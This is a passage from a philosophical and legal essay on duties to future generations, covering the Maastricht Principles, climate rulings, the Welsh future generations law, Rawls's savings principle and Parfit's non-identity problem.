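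Humphreys's worry about priorities is more serious than his worry about boundaries. Page mentions a similar complaint by Beckerman and a co-author, who called global warming "far more glamorous" than the need for better toilets and drains in poor countries. The Principles are meant to prevent such neglect. They require states to remedy violations of living people's rights, and they forbid restrictions for the sake of the future that would impair those rights or fall disproportionately on disadvantaged people. Governments might not respect these conditions, but that concern is about how people use the idea of future generations. A government that uses the people of 2180 as an excuse to neglect its poor citizens fails the poor, but it still has the same duties about 2180.

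### Abortion and people who will never be born

The Maastricht Principles explicitly deny that the rights of future people give embryos or fetuses a right to be born. They also recognise no obligation on anyone to give birth, and they rule out any reading that would justify interference with decisions about pregnancy or abortion.

Basson and colleagues explain that the rights belong to people who will exist, not to people who ought to exist. They hold that in human rights law a person's existence begins at birth, and that no human rights body has ever found voluntary abortion incompatible with human rights. Like Feinberg, they treat rights as conditional on someone coming to exist, so an abortion violates no future person's rights.

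Aguocha (2025) argues in *Fetal and Abortion Rights Under the Maastricht Principles* that it is contradictory for the Principles to deny fetuses any legal protection, because doing so undermines their own aim and conflicts with the Convention on the Rights of the Child, whose preamble mentions protection before as well as after birth. He proposes a basic level of protection for fetuses but accepts that the mother's interests should prevail in a conflict.

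The contradiction disappears if the right depends on birth. People can coherently protect whoever will live in 2180 without promising that any particular person will live. But the drafters' definition oddly places a fetus that will be born next month among future generations because, on their view, it does not yet exist but will. A state that let a factory poison a town's water could therefore violate the fetus's rights, much as the law on prenatal injury would suggest. A pregnant woman's own choices are different because the drafters protect her control over her body, even where those choices affect a child who will be born. Aguocha's deeper disagreement with them is about when a person begins to exist, which no theory about people in 2180 can settle.

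The issue has already reached the courts in South Korea, where the claimants in a climate case included a 20-week-old fetus. Nolan cites the view that lawyers can reduce the risk to reproductive rights by suing on behalf of living children instead of the unborn.

### What courts and governments have granted

Official bodies have mostly been more cautious than the drafters. Four of the best-known texts about future generations give them quite different things:

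| Text | What it grants | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| *Oposa v. Factoran*, Supreme Court of the Philippines, 1993 | Permission to sue for themselves and for later generations | Living children |
| Declaration on Future Generations, UN General Assembly, 2024 | A political promise to safeguard needs and interests | People not yet born, but without giving them a right |
| Climate opinion, Inter-American Court of Human Rights, July 2025 | A right to a healthy climate | Each person individually, and present and future generations collectively |
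| Climate opinion, International Court of Justice, July 2025 | Consideration of later people's interests when states apply their obligations | Future generations, but without giving them a right |

In the Philippine case, a group of children and their parents asked the courts to cancel the country's timber licences. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it and held that the children could sue for their own generation and for later ones, relying on the constitutional right to a balanced and healthful ecology. The Court based the children's standing on responsibility between generations, though lawyers often cite the case as a victory for future generations' rights. It reasoned that by claiming their own right, the children were also carrying out their duty to preserve nature for those who come later. The children could have sued over their own right alone, and the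 Court sent the case back for trial without deciding whether to cancel the licences.

The UN Declaration defines future generations almost as the Maastricht Principles do. In it, governments promised to safeguard the needs and interests of future generations but did not declare that future people have human rights. It is a General Assembly resolution and does not bind states as a treaty would.

The Inter-American Court went furthest, in an advisory opinion that Chile and Colombia requested. It derived a right to a healthy climate from the right to a healthy environment. Each person has an individual right to develop in a climate free from dangerous human interference. Collectively, the right protects the shared interest of present and future generations, and of other species. But the Court did not say that Asha, as an individual, already holds this right, and it did not need to ask whether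 she could be worse off than she would otherwise have been.

The UN General Assembly had asked the International Court of Justice about states' obligations to protect the climate "for States and for present and future generations". The Court treated fairness between generations as a principle that guides the interpretation of existing law, so states must take it into account when they make climate policy. Lawrence (2026), in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations*, finds the opinion "fairly thin" on what states owe future generations, and surprisingly so given the question.

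Giving due weight to someone's interests is a weaker requirement than respecting their rights. *Due Regard for Future Generations*, an article about the rule against states causing serious environmental damage beyond their borders, treats the requirement to consider later people's interests as procedural and asks whether it could also limit what states may decide. A government could carefully consider the interests of people living in 2180 and still choose a policy that leaves them without water, which would violate their right to water if they had one.

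Basson and colleagues describe the human rights of future generations as "emerging as a general principle of law". Their commentary covers developments only up to 30 September 2024, before the Inter-American Court and the International Court of Justice issued their climate opinions. The Inter-American Court's opinion gave the claim some support, at least for a collective interest in the climate. The International Court of Justice had a direct opportunity to endorse the claim but did not.

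## Wales's future generations law: keeping institutions in working order

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 sets out how public bodies should make decisions, but gives future people no rights. The hope is that councils, hospitals and ministries that plan ahead will still work well when later people need them.

The Well-being of Future Generations Act binds 55 public bodies, including the Welsh Government, local authorities, health boards and national park authorities (Minnis 2026). Each must publish objectives and maximise its contribution to seven national goals, such as a healthier Wales, a more equal Wales and a Wales with a thriving Welsh language. It must also try to meet present needs without compromising future generations' ability to meet theirs. This means weighing long-term needs against short-term ones, acting early to prevent problems, cooperating with other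 bodies, checking how its objectives affect those of other bodies, and involving the people concerned.

Ministers appoint a Future Generations Commissioner for seven years to act as guardian of future people's interests. The commissioner's strongest power is to review how a public body applies the Act and recommend changes. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless it has good reason not to or chooses another course. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, carried out two such reviews, one on procurement and one on the Welsh Government itself. Her successor, Derek Walker, has a third under way, Project Ynni (the Welsh word for energy), described in Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026).

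Ministers deliberately did not give people legally enforceable rights against public bodies, as Jane Hutt, then the responsible minister, told the Senedd (Welsh Parliament) Equality and Social Justice Committee during the inquiry for its report *Fit for the Future?* (2026). The Act therefore creates undirected duties, like Article 20a of the German constitution, but courts have dealt with them much less. Caer Smyth, a legal scholar at Cardiff University, told the committee that some of these duties look open to judicial review. But they are procedural, so a court could probably ask whether a council had considered the long term, but not whether it had given the long term enough weight. Several organisations pointed out that nobody has yet successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision.

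### The motorway around Newport

The best-known decision linked to the Act concerns a proposed 23-kilometre motorway south of Newport. It would have relieved congestion on the M4 but crossed the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland. After a public inquiry that sat for 83 days, the inspector recommended building it.

Mark Drakeford, then First Minister, refused the road in *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor around Newport* (Drakeford, 2019) for two reasons, either of which he thought sufficient. His cabinet had decided that Wales could not afford it, and he gave more weight than the inspector had to the permanent damage to the Levels.

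The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2019), then Howe, welcomed the decision. She had objected that the road was a "short-term, 20th century solution" at odds with the Act. But Drakeford's letter mentions the Act in only one paragraph, where he concludes that refusing the road would not breach it. He did not say that building the road would have breached it. The Act probably influenced the public argument, but the letter is poor evidence that the Act determined the result.

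It is also unclear which choice would have been better for later people. Officials had predicted that the road would moderately help lone parents and people in deprived areas. A legal duty to consider the future does not settle how a government should weigh protecting a wetland against easier journeys to work.

Welsh Labour, the party that cancelled the M4 relief road, now supports a relief road again (Mansfield, *Campaigners condemn Labour’s U-turn over M4 relief road*, 2026). The Plaid Cymru government has ruled out the old route but has announced an 18-month study of road improvements around Newport (Black, *A U-turn too far*, 2026). Walker urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*, 2026).

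### What the official reviews found

The Auditor General for Wales, who must examine every body covered by the Act at least once between elections, reported in April 2025 that the Act was changing conversations and influencing planning but not driving the system-wide change its supporters intended. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee reached a similar view in March 2026, finding good practice in places but slow and uneven progress overall. Of the nearly 350 members of the public who took part in its inquiry, few knew much about the Act, though most liked its aims once someone explained them.

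Some evidence suggests that the Act can itself burden institutions. The Vale of Glamorgan Council complained that local partnerships spend nearly half of each five-year cycle preparing an assessment and a plan. The commissioner's office has about £1.6 million a year to influence a public sector that spends almost £30 billion.

Both reviews called for more spending on prevention, which includes mending things before they break. The Welsh Government rejected the Auditor General's recommendation on this, mainly because it did not want to restrict local bodies by setting money aside for a fixed purpose. The committee asked the next government to reconsider. It also recommended that ministers consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges. Its members did not want much stronger powers than that, because they feared damaging the commissioner's relationship with the bodies the office advises.

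### Whether people need institutions as they need water

Water is clearly a basic interest, and most people get it through institutions. Somebody has to test it for uranium, mend the pipeline and stop one farmer from pumping the aquifer dry. A person in 2176 could therefore be short of clean water even if there was plenty in the ground. Medical care and protection from violence also depend on institutions, and almost anyone will want these, whoever they turn out to be. In that sense, the interest in working institutions is basic and doesn't depend on who the future people are.

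However, people lived without courts or health boards for most of human history, and they still had ways of settling disputes and looking after the sick. We can predict that the people of 2176 will need somebody to do these things, but we can't predict that they will need a health service organised like today's. Several of the Act's goals also go beyond basic interests. Many people in Wales care deeply about the Welsh language, but a child born in 2176 could live well without it, just as she could without wilderness.

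Institutions also differ from water in that some of them do harm, as a dictatorship's secret police can while in excellent working order. We need a view about which institutions are just to say which ones we should hand on, but we don't need such a view to work out how much drinking water people need.

Nobody can store an institution for later use. A good clay dyke will hold for centuries with little attention, but a court stops working within weeks if its judges and clerks stop turning up. The present generation can only hand a working court to the people who will run it next, not directly to the people of 2176.

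### Rawls's just savings principle

John Rawls's *just savings principle* requires each generation to save enough to help establish just institutions and then to maintain them. A poor society should save at a low rate and a richer one at a higher rate. Rawls thought that once just institutions are secure, people must still maintain what they have inherited but need not add to it.

Keeping institutions in working order differs greatly from maximising total well-being over time. At a return of 3% a year, £1 saved today becomes about £19 in a century, so a generation that aimed at the largest total might have to live very frugally for the sake of people much better off than itself. Rawls thought this unfair to the earlier generation. His main principle for contemporaries, that inequalities should benefit the worst off, does not settle the matter, because later people cannot improve the position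 of earlier ones.

Rawls derived the savings principle from choices behind the veil of ignorance, where people know that they are contemporaries but not which generation they belong to. Their choice cannot change whether earlier generations saved, so if they cared only about themselves they would choose to save nothing. In 1971 Rawls avoided this result by assuming that they care about their descendants, at least the nearest ones. He later dropped this assumption and asked them to choose the principle they would want all previous generations to have followed. Someone who might have been born after a thousand years of neglect has good reason to want a rule against neglect, even if she does not care about her grandchildren.

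The non-identity problem applies here, as it does to Reiman's use of the veil, because different people would have been born if past generations had saved at a different rate. Rawls's argument is therefore clearer support for a duty to save than for any claim about who is wronged when a generation fails to save.

Preserving our institutions spares later people from having to build courts and hospitals from scratch before they can reform them. It might still seem arrogant, since they may want different institutions. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that laws and constitutions should lapse after 19 years. But leaving nothing behind would also restrict later people, because it is usually easier to abolish an institution than to create one. Israel, for example, abolished its commissioner for future generations, who could delay legislation, after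 a single term.

The institutions Rawls had in mind also let citizens change the law, so his principle is less restrictive than it may sound. The Senedd can amend or repeal the Act, so it does not bind the people of 2176 to the seven goals that earlier voters chose. The worry about binding future people is stronger for arrangements that are hard to undo, such as large public debts or constitutional clauses that no majority can amend. A duty to preserve institutions should therefore include preserving people's power to replace them.

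### A chain of three generations

Many philosophers have tried to show that duties about the future are owed to people already alive, an approach called the *overlap strategy*. Suppose a public authority keeps a low-lying Welsh town dry by maintaining its ditches, pumps and sea wall. Eira is 70 and sits on the council, Dylan is 5, and Nest will be born in 2070, after Eira's death. Each generation's share of the upkeep is £60 million. If one generation neglects the work, the next will have to spend £150 million on repairs.

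| | Eira's generation pays | Dylan's generation pays | What Nest's generation inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both do the upkeep | £60 million | £60 million | Working defences |
| Eira's neglects it and Dylan's repairs it | Nothing | £150 million | Working defences |
| Both neglect it | Nothing | Nothing | Failing defences |

The argument runs as follows:

1. Dylan already exists, so nothing the council decides now can change who he is.
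2. When Nest is a child, Dylan's generation will owe her a town that is safe to live in.
3. If Eira's generation neglects the defences, Dylan's will have to pay £90 million more than its share or fail Nest.
4. Eira's generation owes it to Dylan not to put him in that position.
5. So it owes it to Dylan to do the upkeep, and Dylan's generation will owe the same to Nest.

Every duty in the chain has a living rights-holder by the time anyone must act on it, so neither ignorance about future people nor the contingency of their existence matters. Dylan's generation will also pay for Eira's pension and nursing care, whereas people whose lives never overlap cannot exchange anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this lack of direct reciprocity as one reason justice may seem not to apply between distant generations.

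Gheaus and Meijers explain that Gosseries distinguishes two versions of the strategy. The *containment* version limits the reach of the non-identity problem, which concerns only what people do before somebody's conception. Suppose Eira's generation spent the maintenance fund in 2010, before Dylan was conceived. Dylan cannot claim that he would have been better off otherwise, because he might never have been born, but he can still complain that they have had years since his birth to refill it. The *indirect* version extends to people Eira will never meet, such as Nest, because what Eira owes Dylan includes what he will need to meet his own duties to them.

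Someone may object to step 4 that we don't generally owe people the means to do their duty. If Dylan promises to buy a friend a car, Eira doesn't have to pay for it. But Dylan chose to make that promise, and he won't choose to inherit a town below sea level. In that town, he would be more like a nurse who takes over a ward that the previous nurse left in chaos. The new nurse has to look after the patients anyway and can fairly complain about the extra work.

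Gheaus and Meijers argue that both versions can justify covering more people and requiring more than Gosseries suggests. Gheaus had earlier proposed one way to do this. She argued that children will one day have a right to become parents, provided they can bring up their children adequately. Adequate parenting, on her account, requires giving those children the prospect of being adequate parents in turn, and so on without end. Today's adults would then owe today's children enough to sustain decent lives indefinitely.

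### Other duties to the living

The philosopher Janna Thompson reaches similar conclusions by starting from membership of a political community that outlasts its members. People have interests in what happens after they die. Eira may want later citizens to respect her will, keep the treaties her government signed and look after the nature reserve she helped to create. Thompson argues that someone who makes such demands on successors must accept similar demands from predecessors, and must help maintain a community whose later members can reasonably be asked to honour her demands. On this *relational* account, Eira's duties come from taking part in a cooperative arrangement across generations, so they do not depend on which people join it later.

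The account suits institutions, since a parliament or health service is a cooperative arrangement of this kind. It is less helpful with effects abroad, because emissions from Wales will affect people in Bangladesh who share no political community with Eira. The overlap strategy can cover them, because children now living in Bangladesh will have duties to their own successors.

Many living people want to be able to raise a child with a good chance of a flourishing life. Carey (2022) argues in *Circumventing the Non-identity Problem* that people have a strong interest in having that choice. If a woman can have a child now, in poverty, or wait and have a different child with much better prospects, taking away the option of waiting sets back her interests, even if she would not have waited. A generation that ruins the environment or lets its schools decay does the same to every young person who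 might become a parent.

Carey concludes that duties to living people require much the same outcomes as duties to future people would, if such duties exist. In his analogy, Albert has promised Charlie not to steal from Betty. Stealing would wrong Betty, but even if Albert cannot explain why, his promise to Charlie is reason enough not to do it. Governments can likewise protect the future without first solving the non-identity problem.

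Carey accepts that a thief who thinks only of his promise to Charlie has missed the main point. The nurse example has the same weakness, since the patients have the most reason to complain about a chaotic ward. A theory that explains our duties about Nest only through Dylan seems to leave her out. Carey answers that these reasons are additional, and compatible with any solution that also gives Nest a claim of her own.

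The strategy does help make sense of the Welsh Act's language. In the foreword to the *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (Future Generations Wales, 2026), an invented ten-year-old called Ameerah, writing from 2050, says that Wales made her a promise decades before she was born. Nobody can make a promise to a person who does not exist and whose existence depends partly on whether the promise is kept. Wales could make the promise to Dylan, who will be 29 in 2050 and may have children in Ameerah's class.

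### Harms that appear only after centuries

The chain works best when neglect harms the next generation. Suppose instead that the council builds the cheaper sand dyke, which will hold for 150 years. Dylan and Nest will both be safe behind it all their lives. Stephen Gardiner has argued that overlap between generations does not remove each generation's basic temptation to take benefits now and leave the burdens to much later people.

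The chain of duties from one generation to the next can still cover the dyke, because somebody can replace the dyke in time. The adults of 2150 will owe it to their children to rebuild before the sand gives way, and rebuilding will cost them more if no earlier generation has saved for it. Each generation therefore has a complaint against the one before it for passing on the whole bill. If clay costs £10 million more than sand today and rebuilding later costs £40 million, Eira's generation saves £10 million by choosing sand and leaves its successors a £40 million bill.

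It is much harder for the chain of duties to cover a harm that nobody can prevent once the present generation has acted. A chemical might sink into deep rock, where no one can reach it, and poison wells in 2500. Leaking nuclear waste could be a similar case. Dylan can do nothing about the chemical, and people cannot have a duty to do the impossible, so he does not fail in any duty to Nest. Eira has therefore not stopped him from doing his duty. The chain then implies nothing, although this harm is worse than one Dylan could have repaired.

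Gheaus's argument avoids this result because it starts from what Dylan is entitled to be able to give his children, whether or not he can. If parents in 2500 cannot raise their children in safety, then their own parents could not have given them adequate prospects, and so on back to Dylan. But few people would call Dylan an inadequate parent because his descendants will fall ill nearly five centuries later. It is more natural to think the concern weakens with each generation. If each generation has only nine-tenths of the concern of the one after it, about 12% is left after 20 generations, or roughly 500 years.

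The size of the harm also hardly affects Dylan's complaint. He would have much the same grievance about a chemical that killed a thousand people in 2500 as about one that killed a million. A duty owed to the victims and an undirected duty to prevent disasters would both grow with the number of victims. For harms of this kind we therefore need some other argument, such as threshold harm, a role-based claim or Gosseries's severance strategy. Impersonal considerations, as Gheaus and Meijers call them, are also hardest to avoid in these cases.

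### A generation that does not care

If Dylan and his contemporaries grew up indifferent to what happens after their deaths, Thompson's account would be weaker, because people who make no demands on their successors do not incur duties by making them. They may still benefit from what earlier people left them, but it is less clear that this alone gives them duties to later people. Carey's account is less affected, because taking away a choice sets back people's interests even if they would not have made that choice. On that account, Eira's generation must leave Dylan able to raise a flourishing child whether or not he wants children.

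The version that relies on Dylan's duties doesn't depend on his feelings either. Once Nest exists, he owes her a safe town even if he cares nothing for her, and Eira has to leave him able to provide one. Eira might reply that spending £60 million on defences is pointless if Dylan's generation will let them collapse. That could be a good reason to prefer clay to pumps, or to put the money where Dylan cannot easily spend it, but it does little to justify spending the money on herself. Some of his contemporaries may also behave better than she expects.

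The case is harder if Dylan, at 18, tells Eira not to bother with the upkeep. If she owes the duty to him, it seems that he can release her from it. One answer is that he cannot, just as a parent who receives money for a child's food cannot tell the court to stop the payments because he does not feel like cooking, since the money is for the child. But this answer works only if Nest already matters in her own right before she is born, and the overlap strategy was supposed to let us avoid that assumption.

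Dylan's whole generation is unlikely to agree to waive the upkeep. The council cannot keep the sea out of one street and let it into the next, so as long as some young people in the town want to raise children there, it owes the upkeep to them. If they all waived it, Nest would be protected only by a duty that nobody alive could waive, such as the one in the Welsh Act, which is owed to no one in particular, though the Senedd could repeal it.

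## Two medical programmes: whether a duty weighs less when no one is made worse off

A government might have a duty to protect future people and still be right to give that duty less weight than its duties to people it can make better or worse off. Parfit tested this idea with a choice between two medical programmes.

In Parfit's example, a pregnant woman with Condition J will have a child with a certain disability unless she takes a simple treatment. A woman who has Condition K when she conceives will have a child with the same disability. Doctors cannot treat K, but it always disappears within two months. The government has planned two programmes and can afford only one:

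- **Pregnancy testing** would find women with Condition J and treat them. Each year, 1,000 children who would have had the disability would be born without it.
- **Preconception testing** would find women with Condition K and advise them to wait two months before conceiving. Each year, 1,000 children without the disability would be born instead of 1,000 different children with it.

If nothing else causes the disability and 2,000 children a year now have it, either programme would halve that number.

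Suppose the government cancels pregnancy testing and Leo is born with the disability. The programme would have cured him, so the decision is worse for him. Now suppose it cancels preconception testing instead and Maya is born with the disability. If the programme had gone ahead, her parents would have waited and had a different child. Her life is well worth living, so the decision is not worse for her.

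Parfit removes other differences between the programmes. Their effects on parents are equally good. Testing will not start until a year after the government decides, so none of the children has been conceived when it decides, and the moral status of a fetus does not matter. Parfit assumes that Leo never learns he could have been cured, since knowing this might make his disability harder to bear. The government knows as little about Leo as about Maya, so the case is about contingency and not ignorance.

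### Why Parfit thinks the programmes are equally worthwhile

Parfit holds the *No-Difference View*, that our reasons to prevent a bad effect are equally strong whether or not the effect would be worse for particular people. He argues roughly as follows:

1. Whichever programme the government cancels, 1,000 people a year will have the disability.
2. People like Leo could have been cured, but this does not make them worse off than people like Maya would have been.
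3. So the government should favour people like Leo only if they have a stronger claim to help.
4. They don't have a stronger claim. They would merely be luckier, because theirs is the condition that doctors can treat.
5. So the programmes are equally worthwhile.

If preconception testing prevented even a few more cases, Parfit would choose it.

Someone who disagrees will reject step 4. Parfit compares Leo's life with Maya's, but only Leo can also compare his life with the one he would otherwise have had. The dispute is over whether this gives Leo a stronger claim, so the argument is more useful for explaining the No-Difference View than for proving it.

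In 1984 Parfit knew more people who accepted his verdict than rejected it. In his last essay, he admitted that many people instead hold a *Two-Tier View*, on which bad effects on future people still matter, but matter less, when they don't make those people worse off.

Surveys do not settle whether most people think a duty weighs less when no one is made worse off. *Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem* (2017) asked people how to prevent the birth defects caused by Zika infection in pregnancy. Most preferred controlling mosquitoes, which protects children who would exist anyway, to contraception, which changes who is born. But they may have preferred it because it leaves couples free to have children when they choose, or because it also prevents other diseases that mosquitoes carry. Explaining the non-identity problem to them did not significantly change their preferences.

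### What each account of harm implies

Suppose that the disability is severe enough to put Leo and Maya below the minimum that everyone should have. The accounts of harm then give these results:

| Account of harm | Cancelling pregnancy testing | Cancelling preconception testing |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual harm only | Harms Leo | Harms nobody |
| Threshold harm only | Harms Leo | Harms Maya |
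| Combined account | Harms Leo in both ways | Harms Maya in one way |

An account that recognises only threshold harm treats the programmes alike, but it gives implausible results in some ordinary cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thief steals a rich man's convertible. The owner remains far above any plausible minimum, so the theft causes no threshold harm, yet most people would say that the thief has harmed him. The combined account avoids this problem by counting an act as harmful if it meets the conditions for either kind of harm.

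On the combined account, the government has a reason not to cancel either programme. But cancelling pregnancy testing harms Leo in two ways, so the objection to cancelling it is presumably stronger. If so, the No-Difference View is false.

One reply is that a second kind of harm need not add weight. Suppose a shop must refund a customer if a kettle is faulty or if it arrives late. A customer whose kettle is both faulty and late gets one refund. Similarly, either kind of harm may be enough to support the same objection. If so, the government should treat the programmes alike, although its reasons for each differ. The Encyclopedia leaves open whether the reply succeeds.

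The philosopher Elizabeth Harman gives a reason to doubt it. If we harm someone who would have existed anyway, we cause them to suffer and also deprive them of a life without that suffering. In Maya's case the government does only the first. Harman thinks this makes the harm to people like Maya less serious, but "not very much".

Woollard, in *Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?*, argues that harm which leaves nobody worse off still needs a justification, but is much easier to justify. Suppose that Barney is about to shoot Victor dead, and that Adam cannot stop him. Adam can save a stranger's life, but only in a way that kills Victor first. Woollard thinks Adam may do so, although he may not kill Victor to spare the stranger a scraped knee. If Victor were not about to die anyway, it would be wrong for Adam to kill him even to save two strangers. Our reasons to stop polluting may therefore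 be weaker than we thought, since polluting benefits people alive today.

However, Victor will be shot whatever Adam does, whereas the water shortage is avoidable. If the county above the shrinking aquifer pumps less, nobody has to go short of water, even though Rosa herself could not have had more. Woollard accepts that harm might carry a different weight in the pollution case, but she thinks the difference would need to be explained.

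If the disability is mild enough to leave both Leo and Maya above the minimum, cancelling preconception testing does not harm Maya in either way. The combined account then gives the government a reason to help Leo but not Maya. So the account comes closest to the No-Difference View when basic needs are at stake.

### How much more harm to existing people should count

Governments face choices much like Parfit's. Sodium valproate, a common epilepsy drug, causes birth defects in about one in ten fetuses whose mothers take it during pregnancy. *The Two-Tier Problem* (Wilkinson 2024) compares two programmes to prevent these defects. One would detect pregnancies early and change the mother's medicine, which would help children who would exist anyway. The other would require women on the drug to use effective contraception. Wilkinson assumes this would only delay conception, so different children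 would be born.

If contraception prevented twice as many birth defects as early detection, someone who gives more than twice as much weight to helping people who would exist anyway should choose early detection, while someone who gives less than twice as much should choose contraception. But Wilkinson finds that no defender of a Two-Tier View has been able to say how large the extra weight is. To the philosopher Jeff McMahan, it seems slight in some cases and vast in others, and he admits he cannot explain why.

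A Two-Tier View could also reward evasion. Wilkinson imagines a drug company that learns its medicine causes birth defects. Instead of making the medicine safer, the company adds a harmless ingredient that changes when women ovulate. Any child with a birth defect is now a different child from the one who would have been conceived without the medicine, so on this view the defect seems to count for less. Yet the added ingredient surely does not make the medicine any more acceptable.

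Parfit's main objection is that the view can rank outcomes in a circle. In his example, there are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lives to 60 | Lives to 80 | Never exists |
| B | Lives to 80 | Never exists | Lives to 60 |
| C | Never exists | Lives to 60 | Lives to 80 |

Tom is the only person who exists in both A and B, and he lives 20 years longer in B. Dick's life in A is 20 years longer than Harry's in B, but a Two-Tier View gives this difference less weight because Dick and Harry are different people. On that view, B is therefore better than A. By the same reasoning, C is better than B because of Harry, and A is better than C because of Dick. Parfit thinks the three outcomes are equally good, since each contains one life of 80 years and one of 60.

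Wilkinson avoids the circle by applying the extra weight to what people ought to do rather than to how good the outcomes are. In cases like Parfit's case of Jack, many people think a doctor should give a dying patient one more year of life, even if the same money could let a couple have a much longer-lived child than they otherwise would. But if the patient has not yet been conceived, and the money would pay for research that will one day give him the extra year, it is much less clear that he should come first. Without the money he would lose a year in both versions, so counterfactual harm cannot explain the difference. Wilkinson attributes it to the doctor's special duties to an existing patient.

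On this view, officials who choose between Parfit's programmes should treat them alike and prefer whichever prevents more cases, because they have no such relationship with Leo or Maya. But Wilkinson accepts that officials, doctors and parents may have special duties to babies already born. They might then have to pay for very expensive treatment for these babies even if the same money could prevent many more cases in future children.

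### A risky policy now or later

The severance strategy seems to avoid these questions, because it allows a policy to be unjust without harming anyone. Unruh argues that they come back as soon as we ask how injustice and harm combine. In a variant of Risky Policy, a government must choose between two energy policies:

- The first is safe for a hundred years but then endangers people whose existence depends on the choice.
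- The second is similarly risky, but the danger comes within this century and threatens people who will exist whatever the government chooses.

Suppose that both policies place unjust burdens on the people they endanger. On the ordinary, counterfactual account of harm, only the second policy also harms the people it endangers. Unruh thinks that, other things being equal, an act that harms somebody is worse than one that does not. So there is a reason against the second policy that does not apply to the first, and it seems the government should choose to endanger the distant people.

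Gosseries could accept this. He treats justice as only one part of ethics, so he could say that our duties of justice to both groups are equally strong and that the difference lies in some other part. But the government has to make one decision, and an equal claim of justice would not make the distant people any safer. Another reply is to use a threshold account of harm, on which both policies harm their victims. This works only if counterfactual harm adds no further weight, and the combined account already had that problem.

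### Discounting later people's interests

Unruh adds that non-identity might justify discounting later people's interests, a practice the Maastricht Principles treat as discrimination. Duncan Purves has defended a version of this view. Lloyd (2021) explains Purves's argument in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*. People further away in time are more likely to owe their existence to a present policy, and if their lives are worth living, they have some reason to be glad about it. Purves therefore uses distance in time as a stand-in for a policy's effect on who exists, and doesn't claim that time matters in itself.

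Giving less weight to harm when its victims owe their existence to the policy differs greatly from discounting harm at a fixed yearly rate. Parfit calculated that at 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. If harm to people who owe their existence to the policy instead counted half as much, and Parfit is right that this group includes everyone after one or two centuries, the weight of later harm would fall to a half by then and stay there. Two deaths in 500 years would count as much as one death next year.

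Distance in time is also a poor guide to whether a person's existence depended on an earlier choice. The child cut by the broken glass in the wood a hundred years later would have existed anyway, so the injury should count in full. Leo and Maya may be born in the same week, but only Maya's disability would count for less. Being glad about a policy also does not obviously weaken a complaint about it, as the example of the airline that refused to sell a ticket suggests.

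Unruh points out that the argument also applies to benefits. If benefiting people means making them better off than they would have been, a government that restores a river for the people of 2326 benefits none of them. Its reasons to restore the river would be weaker too, unless a benefit can be measured against a minimum or consist in having a good life.

### What a weaker duty requires

Whether a duty exists and how much it weighs are separate questions. Suppose a government must store a toxic chemical at one of three sites. Site A will leak in 50 years and leave 1,000 of today's children without safe water. Site B will leak in 300 years and leave 1,500 people without safe water, none of whom would have existed if the government had chosen another site. Site C is safe but costs more. The positions compare as follows:

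| Position | Better choice if C is unavailable | Reason to pay for C instead of using B |
|---|---|---|
| Only counterfactual harm counts | B | None based on harm to the people near B |
| Harm counts double if it leaves people worse off than they would have been | B (1,500 against 2,000) | Yes, but half as strong as for people who would exist anyway |
| No-Difference View | A | Yes, and just as strong |

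The second position gives the same answer as the first when the government chooses between A and B, but it is closer to the No-Difference View once C is available. Even at half weight, 1,500 people's need for safe water is a stronger reason than a small saving for taxpayers. So a Two-Tier View usually puts later people's basic needs ahead of present people's comforts. The view matters most when a limited budget forces a choice between later people's needs and those of people who will exist anyway.

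The law can also recognise a duty in such cases without protecting a victim like Maya any less. Wilkinson cites the 2021 English case *Toombes v Mitchell*, in which a doctor had failed to advise a woman to take folic acid before she conceived. Her daughter was born with spina bifida. With proper advice, the woman would have delayed conception and had a different child, but the court still found the doctor negligent.
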